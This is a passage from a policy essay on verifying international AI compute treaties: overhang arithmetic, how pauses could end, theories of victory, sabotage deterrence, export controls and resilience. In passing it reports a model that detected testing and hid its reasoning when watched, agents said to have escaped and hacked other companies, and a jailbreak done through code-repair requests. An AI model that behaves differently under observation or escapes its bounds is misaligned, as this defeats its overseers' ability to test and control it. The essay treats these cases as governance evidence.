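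The length of the delay may also matter less than this comparison suggests. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* argues that governments should care more about how much effort goes into safety and how large a "safety tax" developers can bear, meaning the extra cost and delay they can accept to make systems safe. On that view, one year in which companies used 30% of their computing for safety could be worth more than two years at 5%. A slow pace might make the higher share easier to sustain, because companies would still have new products to sell.

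### How big is the overhang?

Stopping has a cost that slowing down mostly avoids, which is that unused chips pile up. Consider a country whose largest training run uses a million chips. It halts training for two years, but its stock of chips keeps doubling each year:

1 million × 2 × 2 = 4 million.

On the day the halt ends, developers can start a run four times as large as their last one. Without the halt, they would have doubled the size twice, a year apart, and could have found problems in the intermediate models before building the larger ones. Alexander objects that a simple pause replaces this gradual progress with a single jump.

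A fourfold rise from chips alone would deliver at once roughly the growth in compute that frontier training runs have recently gained each year. Better methods would enlarge the jump. If they improved 3× a year throughout the halt, the first new run would be equivalent to one 36 times the size of the last. But the halt would probably slow that improvement, and developers would need time to connect four million chips and get a run of that size to work.

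Limits on chip production reduce the jump in available compute when a halt ends. If the stock grew 50% a year, the jump after two years would be 2.25×, and if factories only replaced failed chips, there would be no jump from hardware. The other remedy, a stepped release, works badly alone. If the parties doubled the permitted run each year after the halt while the stock also kept doubling, the stock would always allow a run four times the limit. They would have to quadruple the limit every year to catch up in two years. If production fell to replacement level when the halt ended, two yearly doublings would be enough.

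People disagree about how fast chips would accumulate during a pause. Alexander assumed that a pause would not slow hardware progress at all. That may be too pessimistic, because companies that cannot train larger models have less reason to buy chips. But they would still want chips for inference. Semafor's *View* argues that existing AI could drive years of growth and that the benefits require more data centres. No country has halted frontier training, so there are no measurements to settle the question.

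Some treaty supporters would accept the overhang. *Five counterintuitive insights* says growth in compute is good while countries are cooperating, provided they have prepared for a breakdown. Plan A prepares for one with what the AI Futures Project calls mutually assured compute destruction, in which each side can destroy the other's chips but would lose its own by doing so. This arrangement would remove the overhang only if a government were willing to carry out the threat within the two weeks or so that a large breakout might take.

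### Ways to end it

An agreement can say how it ends, or it can leave the ending to whoever loses patience first.

| Ending | Who decides | Evidence needed | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed date | The negotiators, when they sign | None | The date arrives before the safety work is done |
| Capability or safety milestone | A technical body, if the parties trust one | Tests and safety cases that rival experts have tried to refute | The tests mislead, or nobody can meet the condition |
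| Joint vote | The member governments | Whatever persuades them | Deadlock, so the default wins |
| Gradual rise in the limit | A technical body, within bounds set by governments | Good results at each step before the next | Lobbying turns the schedule into a promise |
| Collapse | The first party to leave | None | The whole overhang is released at once |

A fixed end date makes an agreement easier to sign, because nobody has to fear giving up AI for good. But it also lets every developer plan to have chips, code and data ready by then. A country with enough chips could finish a very large training run within about two weeks, so developers would spend the months before that date racing to prepare.

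Milestones tie the ending to the reason for the pause, but two events of 2026 show how they can go wrong. In August OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks while it secured its research environments and expanded monitoring, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas*. OpenAI set the conditions and judged whether it had met them. Rodriguez reports that outside testers later told the company they could not determine whether its new model, Astra, was safe, but OpenAI still released it. About half the time, Astra detected that it was being tested, and it wrote down much less of its reasoning when told that someone was reading it.

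In the other case, the condition for lifting the restriction may have been impossible to meet. In June the White House used export controls to shut down two Anthropic models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, after learning of a "jailbreak", a way around Fable's safeguards. It said Fable could return once Anthropic had fixed the jailbreak. Zvi explains in *AI #173* that the jailbreak was to ask Fable to repair insecure code, which reveals where the weaknesses are. He argues that no company can fix this without making the model worse at programming. A treaty that required developers to prove a model could never help an attacker would have the same flaw, so its own terms would never allow it to end.

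A capability milestone can also determine where development pauses. In Plan A's scenario, as summarised by ITmedia's *「AIがもたらす破滅の回避には米中合意が必要」 レポートが描く人類とAIの生存戦略*, the United States and China pause new models in 2029. From 2030 to 2035 they let AI advance to the level of top human experts. They hold it there until 2039 while alignment research matures, and loosen the limits from 2040 if researchers have confirmed that it is safe. Much therefore depends on who confirms this. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, by a critic of the AI Futures Project, objects that the plan describes in detail how governments would see each other's computing but contains no decision procedures.

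With a joint vote, the default can matter more than the voters' opinions. If two governments each have a 70% chance of wanting to continue, independently of each other, the regime survives 49% of the time when both must agree to continue it and 91% of the time when both must agree to end it. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues also favors continuation, because its limits stay in place until the Council agrees by consensus to change them. A government that loses such a vote can still withdraw.

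Raising the limit gradually gives researchers a chance to compare each new model with their predictions before developers build the next. Raising the draft treaty's limit from 10²⁴ to 10²⁶ FLOP would take seven doublings, or three and a half years at one doubling every six months. But if methods improved 10× a year, each six-month step would raise effective compute about sixfold rather than twofold, so the body that sets the limit would have to account for better methods as well as the number of operations.

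### Could a pause last for ever, or end too soon?

In the 2023 debate, Matthew Barnett (not the Barnett who wrote *The Closing Window*) argued that people who ask for a short pause may get an indefinite one. He gave a 10% to 50% chance that society would hold back advanced AI for more than ten extra years with no predictable end date. The 1974 pause on recombinant DNA research ended quickly, but the 1958 moratorium on above-ground nuclear tests later became a treaty, and Germany's three-month suspension of nuclear plants in 2011 became part of a complete phase-out.

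Barnett expected AI to follow the second pattern because nobody can strictly prove that a new system is safe, least of all one that might hide its intentions. Because of the overhang, a longer pause would also mean a bigger jump on release, so governments would have more reason to extend it each time. Keeping it going for decades would mean policing ever smaller computers and ordinary research, which he thought would probably require a worldwide police state. Meanwhile, people would go without the medicine and wealth that AI could bring.

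Alexander replied that global treaties usually fail because countries don't sign them or don't keep them, and that voters who dislike AI would stop supporting a ban once it threatened their laptops. Even with drastic limits on computing, he could not get a forecasting tool to predict transformative AI any later than 2070. He was less sure about ordinary regulation. He noted that California had almost stopped building houses without a planned ban or a police state. Barnett answered that a housing ban can tolerate exceptions, while a ban on AI fails if someone can train a model in Switzerland.

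Alexander did share the worry about the harm an endless pause would do. He gave AI about a 20% chance of destroying the world, but thought that a world without AI had a more than 50% chance of extinction or severe decline within a century, most likely because of engineered diseases. Holly Elmore, who organises protests for a pause, objected that he had not considered the possibility that nobody ever solves alignment, in which case she would want the pause to continue.

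The opposite danger is that a pause ends before anyone is ready. Zach Stein-Perlman, another participant, described how the United States might see China catching up and abandon the pause. Developers would then exploit the whole overhang, even if the plan had been to limit compute until the dangerous period was over. Nora Belrose expected outsiders' progress to act as a deadline, with political pressure building until governments could no longer lift the limits gradually. She also predicted that the debate over when to end the pause would become a culture war with little connection to the state of safety research.

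American opinion currently favours Barnett's scenario. Wiblin's *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster* cites polling in which 67% of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly and 2% too slowly. But the president opposes binding regulation and can veto it, and a company that holds back alone loses customers and researchers every week. A compute treaty in particular looks more likely to end early than to become an endless pause, because its technical lifetime may be only about three years and either main party could end it by leaving.

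The parties could limit both risks by deciding in advance what happens when the strict phase expires. If the halt lasted two years and both governments had to vote to extend it, neither could trap the other in it. If a slowly rising limit then replaced the halt, with chip production still restricted, a failed vote would not immediately set off a race.

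## Can verification be a theory of victory, and how does it compare with other tools?

A compute regime can end in an orderly way and still leave the world no safer than before. A plan for making the world safe is called a theory of victory. The term comes from military strategy, where it means the conditions for winning a war and a broad plan for bringing them about. In AI governance, it means an end state in which the risk of existential catastrophe from AI is negligible and stays so, together with a strategy that could plausibly get there.

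The end state should last for hundreds or thousands of years, because even a small yearly risk adds up. A 1% chance of catastrophe each year amounts to 63% over a century, and a 0.1% chance to about 10%. The end state should also leave people free to change course later, so a perfectly secure dictatorship would not count. The strategy has to specify what people should do, which rules out hoping that AI hits a natural limit. People also have to be willing to do it, which rules out persuading every company to stop voluntarily.

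The plan also has to work if some of its factual assumptions are wrong. Nobody knows how soon or how suddenly AI will become dangerous, or how hard it will be to control. So a robust theory of victory would probably be a set of conditional plans, such as one to use if China is two years behind and another if it has caught up.

By these standards, verification is not a theory of victory. A regime that would remain technically effective for perhaps three years cannot be the end state, but it could help reach one. How much it would help depends on which end state people want.

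### Three possible end states

The simplest candidate is a moratorium that bans AI beyond some threshold indefinitely. People could keep using less powerful systems, and could lift the ban if someone developed robust safeguards. A moratorium needs verification more than any other candidate, because it depends on institutions with real control over who has computing power and how they use it. Some physicists wanted similar control over nuclear weapons. Albert Einstein argued for world government because he found the alternatives, preventive war and a world of nuclear-armed states, intolerable. But countries would give up much more by banning AI, because it is useful for almost everything, while a nuclear weapon has only one use.

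An indefinite ban would also eventually have to cover ordinary computers as well as data centres, unless AI methods stopped improving first. Some people who favour a temporary moratorium think that controlling data centres alone might be enough for 10 or 20 years. That is several times the three-year planning estimate, so the controls would last that long only if technical progress were unusually slow or limits on research were very effective.

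Another candidate is an "AI leviathan", a well-controlled AI system, or an agency equipped with one, powerful enough to stop everyone else from building dangerous AI. Whoever developed such a system first could impose it on the world, or several countries could create it together. Bertrand Russell proposed something like the first version shortly after Hiroshima, when only the United States had the bomb. He suggested that Americans use their temporary superiority to insist on disarmament elsewhere, and accepted that this might take a war or two. A leviathan would solve the moratorium's enforcement problem, but people might never be able to correct a mistake in its design. Samuel Hammond, who has written a series of essays on the idea, argues for a "bounded" leviathan that stays under human control, but anyone who wanted to misuse it could then target the controls.

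Verification could show the partners in a joint project that nobody was building a rival system and that the project was using its chips as agreed, but not that the finished AI had the goals its makers intended. If a moratorium had a 30% chance of holding without a leviathan, a leviathan would be the better choice only if it had more than a 30% chance of staying under control and using its power well. Records of computation help very little in estimating that chance.

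The last candidate is what Vitalik Buterin, the founder of Ethereum, called defensive acceleration. People would develop protective technologies faster than dangerous ones, so that defence stayed ahead of attack. Some inventions would have to wait for the right defences, but nobody would have to give up any technology for good. Of the three end states, this one suits a temporary compute regime best, because the limits could lapse once the defences were in place.

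Defenders may not be able to gain the advantage in every field. Protective products often earn companies less than other products, and inventors cannot always tell in advance whether a technology will favour attack or defence. IFP thinks attackers have a large advantage in biology. Attackers mainly lack information and practical know-how, which AI can supply, while defenders mainly lack factories and equipment, which take time to build.

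Verification would help achieve any of the three end states but would not be enough on its own, so it is a reasonable investment for anyone who has not yet chosen among them.

### Does the idea carry over from war?

Some critics reject the concept of a theory of victory. They say military planners derive theirs from long study of what failed in earlier wars, and nobody has comparable experience with advanced AI. They also doubt that any country could keep a monopoly on it, since Soviet spies took nuclear secrets from Los Alamos and software is even harder to protect. Defenders answer that the Soviet Union still needed several years to build a bomb, and that Russell's plan relied on threats, not secrecy.

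The critics are right that the evidence for any such plan is thin. The comparison with war is also imperfect, because a war can end when one side surrenders, but people will still know how to build AI after any treaty. "Victory" would therefore have to mean maintaining the treaty permanently. The concept is still useful because asking for an end state shows what many proposals for a pause leave out. They explain in detail how to stop AI development but say little about what should be true before it resumes.

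### The chain of conditions

A compute regime would lead to a good outcome by its intended route only if five things all happened. The table gives each an invented probability, assuming that everything above it has happened.

| Condition | Illustrative probability | Effect on the total of adding 10 points here |
|---|---|---|
| Governments reach an agreement | 20% | +50% |
| The checks work | 70% | +14% |
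| The regime lasts long enough | 50% | +20% |
| People use the time well | 50% | +20% |
| The limits end safely | 60% | +17% |

The chance that all five happen is

0.2 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.021,

or about 2%. None of the five numbers is absurdly low, but the product is.

Adding ten percentage points to one of these probabilities raises the total most when that probability is the lowest, which here is the chance of an agreement. That chance may also be the hardest to raise, because signing a treaty is a political decision that engineers cannot secure by improving a network tap. However, better tools would also make a treaty easier to sign. If they raised the chance that the checks work from 70% to 80%, and the chance of an agreement from 20% to 25%, the total would rise to 3%. That is a relative increase of 43%, three times what better checks would achieve if they had no effect on the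 negotiations.

The later conditions may also be more likely than they look, because governments that signed a strict treaty would probably be worried enough to pay for inspectors and safety research. If each of the last four conditions had an 80% chance once an agreement existed, the chance of meeting all the conditions would be about 8%. The odds might be much worse if governments signed in a panic after a disaster.

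These totals are not the chance that AI turns out well, since people might avoid a catastrophe without any treaty. Suppose the chance of a good outcome is 60% without a regime and 95% if all five conditions hold. A 2.1% chance of gaining those 35 points adds about 0.7 points on average. There is also an 18% chance that governments sign and something later goes wrong. If such a failure lowered the chance of a good outcome by 4 points on average, perhaps because a sudden exit released an overhang, it would cancel the gain. If each of the last four conditions had an 80% chance of holding, the gain would be almost 3 points, and a failure would have to lower the chance of a good outcome by about 24 points to cancel it.

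So the later conditions deserve work even while an agreement looks remote, because they largely determine whether it would be worth signing. The calculation is too pessimistic in treating every condition as all or nothing. A regime that collapsed after a year could still leave behind better safety tests and a list of everyone's data centres.

### How other tools compare

Governments and companies have other ways to reduce the risk, and each has its own chain of conditions.

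| Tool | End state | What must be true | How it fails | Relation to verification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technological lead and export controls | Democracies are far enough ahead to set the rules | Rivals cannot smuggle, rent, copy or steal their way back, and the leader uses its lead for safety | The lead shrinks, or the leader keeps racing | Supports it through chip tracking, but can conflict with negotiations |
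| Deterrence by sabotage | No state dares to seek dominance through AI | Rivals can see violations and credibly threaten to stop them | False alarms, escalation, or sabotage that only delays | Supports it with evidence, and might eventually replace it |
| Domestic audits and licensing | Every powerful model in the country has passed an independent review | The regulator is competent, and foreign developers follow similar rules or are far behind | Companies capture the regulator, or development moves abroad | Supports it by extending the rules to rivals |
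| Voluntary restraint | No developer builds what it cannot control | Every leading company holds back, including new ones | One company breaks ranks | Supports it, and can replace trust with evidence |
| Resilience | Society can withstand attacks and accidents involving AI | Defences arrive before dangerous abilities spread | Attack stays ahead, or the danger is one that defences cannot stop | Supports it by providing time |

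### Staying ahead

Anthropic's *2028* (2026) argues for an American lead by describing two scenarios for that year. In the first, the United States has tightened its export controls and stopped Chinese companies from using its models' outputs to train their own, and American models are 12 to 24 months ahead. In the second, the controls have stayed loose and Chinese companies are only a few months behind. Anthropic argues that a close race would push companies to release models without proper testing and make governments reluctant to regulate. It also thinks talks with China about safety would go best if America had a large lead. Anthropic competes with the Chinese companies, so it has a commercial interest in this policy.

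IFP estimates that the United States currently leads China in AI by about eight months. The United States has a 50- to 100-fold advantage in producing AI computing power, but only about a tenfold advantage in access to it, because Chinese companies buy some American chips legally, smuggle others and rent more abroad. Tighter controls could increase the access advantage to well over a hundredfold, but this would lengthen the lead by only several months. By one industry estimate, stopping Chinese companies from distilling American models would add about seven more months. In the best case, the lead would exceed two years.

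With a two-year lead, American companies could work at half pace for four years before China caught up. This would delay their own most dangerous systems by two years without anyone else's consent, but they do not have to use the lead this way. IFP warns that companies cannot yet prevent a capable state from stealing their models' weights, and such a theft would erase the lead at once. It also expects high-risk capabilities to spread eventually as methods improve. Like verification, a lead therefore buys time and needs an end state.

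Some of the same work serves both strategies. A register of chip sales would help the United States enforce its export controls and would later give treaty inspectors a starting point. The conflict between them is mainly political. A country two years ahead has less reason to accept mutual limits than one about to lose its lead, and China may see an offer of limits from a much stronger rival as an attempt to keep it in second place.

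Export controls also encourage China to make its own chips, which no foreign register covers. Anthropic finds little evidence that Chinese chipmaking spurred by the controls threatens American leadership, and cites an analysis in which Huawei produces computing power equal to 4% of Nvidia's output in 2026 and 2% in 2027. But even 2% could be a lot for inspectors to miss. If Nvidia's yearly output were equal to ten million H100s, 2% would be 200,000 H100s, enough for a training run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in about ten weeks.

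The two strategies work best in sequence. A lead can give engineers time to finish the verification tools, and governments can negotiate before the lead ends.

### Deterrence by sabotage

States might also restrain each other by threatening to wreck each other's AI projects. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. The paper describes MAIM as a dynamic that may soon exist between the major powers, and denies advocating attacks. If one state bid for dominance, its rivals could start with covert sabotage and escalate to open cyberattacks, strikes on data centres and finally wider hostilities. Hendrycks has suggested that one trigger could be a fleet of thousands of AI systems doing AI research without human help.

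According to *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), such deterrence needs clear red lines that rivals can monitor, along with the ability and the will to carry out a threat. The threat must also be large enough, and the other side must respond to costs and benefits as expected. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) uses a similar checklist and finds serious problems with most of it. (The essay gives its author's view, and MIRI notes that pieces in the series do not speak for the whole institute.)

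Automated research develops gradually out of ordinary programming, so there may be no obvious moment for a state to strike with sabotage. Sabotage also probably only delays a project. If attackers corrupt a training run, its developers can go back to the last good copy. Even Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's nuclear centrifuges, probably affected only 11% of the centrifuges it could have reached. If an attack every three months destroyed one month's work, a project that needed 12 months of work would take 18. A state might well accept that six-month delay if it expected to dominate the world once the project was finished.

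MIRI's essay also argues that the proposal is circular, because states are supposed to use the threat of sabotage to demand inspections but need something like inspections to know when to make the threat.

The threat of sabotage may not be credible either. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, point out that the United States said in 2018 that it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. China's leaders might rather risk American dominance than nuclear retaliation. Deterrence would also require governments to see training an AI model as the provocation, but most people regard training as normal business and a missile strike on a data centre as an outrage.

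AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) warns that American analysts might see China stockpiling chips for a national cloud service and mistakenly conclude that it was close to superintelligence, or might miss a better algorithm altogether. Senior officials from the Biden and Trump administrations said that the Chinese company DeepSeek had surprised them with its R1 model in January 2025. In the earlier example of ambiguous evidence, only about a third of the inspectors' alarms came from actual cheating, so a state that answered every alarm with sabotage would attack an honest rival about twice as often as a cheating one.

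Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that most of these dangers come from the race to superintelligence and would exist without MAIM. They argue that vague red lines can still deter, and give the example that nobody has tested exactly how destructive a cyberattack on the American power grid would have to be to provoke a nuclear response. They also say that, in most projections, fully automated research would take months or years to produce superintelligence, which would leave rivals time to act. They see MAIM as temporary, and want it to hold for some years until states can move to a form of deterrence that is easier to verify. They think states will not rush to accept inspections without a strong reason, and that the fear of sabotage would provide it.

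This last argument is the most persuasive, but it makes sabotage a route to verification rather than an alternative. The two could strengthen each other. Verification would provide better evidence than spying, and the threat of sabotage could help with enforcement, because inspectors alone cannot stop a state that has its own chips and factories. But the two also conflict, because sabotage works only while data centres stay vulnerable, and an accurate declaration to inspectors would also serve as a list of targets. A state that feared attack would have good reason to leave out its most important sites.

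MIRI's essay proposes much earlier red lines, at the manufacture of advanced chips or the concentration of chips in data centres, because outsiders can monitor both. A threat tied to those red lines would resemble a compute treaty with military enforcement.

### Audits, promises and resilience

A government can regulate its own companies without waiting for a treaty, though IFP warns that American companies might then fall behind their Chinese rivals. California and New York already require frontier companies to publish safety frameworks, but IFP says neither state's law would have required OpenAI to disclose that its agents had escaped and hacked other companies. The FRONTIER Act, introduced in Congress in July 2026, would require developers to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours and to file confidential reports on the risks of models they use internally.

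Regulators would need enough expertise to question what companies tell them, and IFP recommends a budget of at least $84 million a year for CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing body. An international verifier could start from a regulator's records, but it could not trust them without checking, because the government that produced them might be cheating.

Voluntary promises are quicker to make than laws. Both American and Chinese companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments in Seoul in 2024. But such promises usually work only if everyone keeps them. If ten developers each independently had a 90% chance of keeping a promise, the chance that all ten would keep it would be only 35%. Verification could help by letting each company commit to restraint on the condition that the others do the same. IFP suggests, for example, that companies might prove to one another, without revealing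 their data, that they are not training models on research into making viruses more dangerous.

Resilience is the ability to withstand and recover from major disruptions caused by AI. Stronger defences would let AI become more capable before governments needed to limit it, and a country can start building them alone. IFP proposes a three-year programme using frontier models to find and repair flaws in widely used software, and spending $80 million a year on detecting new pathogens early.

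Defenders must act quickly because dangerous AI abilities spread. IFP estimates that Chinese and openly available models trail the frontier by about eight months, and that AI's abilities in cyberattack and defence double roughly every five months. By the time most attackers have today's abilities, defenders with access to the best models should have tools about three times as capable. That advantage helps little if hospitals and power companies have not installed the security fixes. Resilience also offers little protection against an AI system that gains control of important institutions, or against a government that uses AI to make itself impossible to remove from power.

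### The case against verification as a strategy

Perhaps the most serious objection to verification, even if it works, is that it would give governments too much power. Inspectors would know who owned computing power and who rented it, software might judge the purpose of people's work, and officials might be able to switch off chips remotely. A government could use any of these powers against journalists or political opponents. Anthropic observes that authoritarian governments have always needed people to carry out surveillance and repression, and that AI may remove this limit. Such a government would have much to gain from controlling a regime that decided who could use powerful AI. An agreement between the existing powers might also preserve the current balance between them. Wildeford and Delaney say that accepting MAIM could mean giving up the chance to use AI to make the world more liberal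 and democratic, and a compute treaty could have the same effect.

Supporters can reply that a regime for data centres would monitor industrial buildings, not private homes, and that sealed machines could check work without revealing it to officials. A race also concentrates power, and IFP warns that a company that automated its research might keep far more capable models for itself than anyone else could obtain. These are good answers for a short regime aimed at large sites, but they fail for a permanent one because it would eventually have to reach into homes. A treaty could therefore set a minimum size for the clusters inspectors may monitor, and expire if the limits could no longer work without monitoring smaller ones.

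Verification could also give governments false confidence. Suppose a government thinks there is a 20% chance that its rival has a secret programme, and inspectors who would detect such a programme 80% of the time report finding nothing. If false alarms never happen, the chance of a secret programme falls to about 5%. But if the inspectors would really detect only 40% of such programmes, the chance is 13%. The government might cut its intelligence budget or postpone its defences because it had underestimated the risk by more than half. Even an accurate report would cover only compute, and AI Frontiers notes that better algorithms, new model designs and more efficient use of data may matter just as much.

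But the alternative to imperfect inspection is usually guesswork. Without a treaty, the same government would have only its original 20% and whatever its spies could find. The danger is that governments will overrate the inspectors. They can reduce this risk by paying independent teams to try to beat the system and publishing how often they succeed. They should also keep spending on intelligence and defence after they sign, because a government that planned to cut that spending would be safer without the treaty.

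A third complaint is that verification takes people and political attention from work that would help with or without a treaty. Skilled engineers could instead secure software or study how models deceive their users. A president who spent years pursuing a treaty with only a 20% chance of success might neglect laws that could pass this year. The complaint is weak on the technical side. The field has about 50 people by IFP's optimistic count, so even a tenfold expansion would take few engineers from other work. Much of the work would also be useful without a treaty. For example, a small, highly secure data centre, which would cost $37–50 million according to an estimate IFP cites, could protect model weights from theft and allow safer tests of dangerous models. The complaint is stronger in politics, because leaders can pursue only a few difficult projects at once. This is a reason to build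 the tools now and leave the hardest diplomacy until both governments show real interest.

The most obvious drawback of a regime is losing the benefits of more advanced AI, including faster economic growth and new treatments for disease. Existing models would keep running, but some discoveries may need better ones. Verification could reduce this loss. IFP warns that with only crude checks, "pacing" could become a euphemism for pausing. More precise checks would let a regime restrict only the most dangerous research and leave the remaining chips available for medicine and other applications.

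Restrictions on data centres may disrupt AI progress even without a verification regime. IFP reports that fourteen American states are considering moratoriums on data centres, that New York has paused permits for the largest ones, and that Texas has stopped approving new grid connections until it completes an audit. These measures restrict computing for hospitals as much as for frontier developers, and none requires China to do anything in return.
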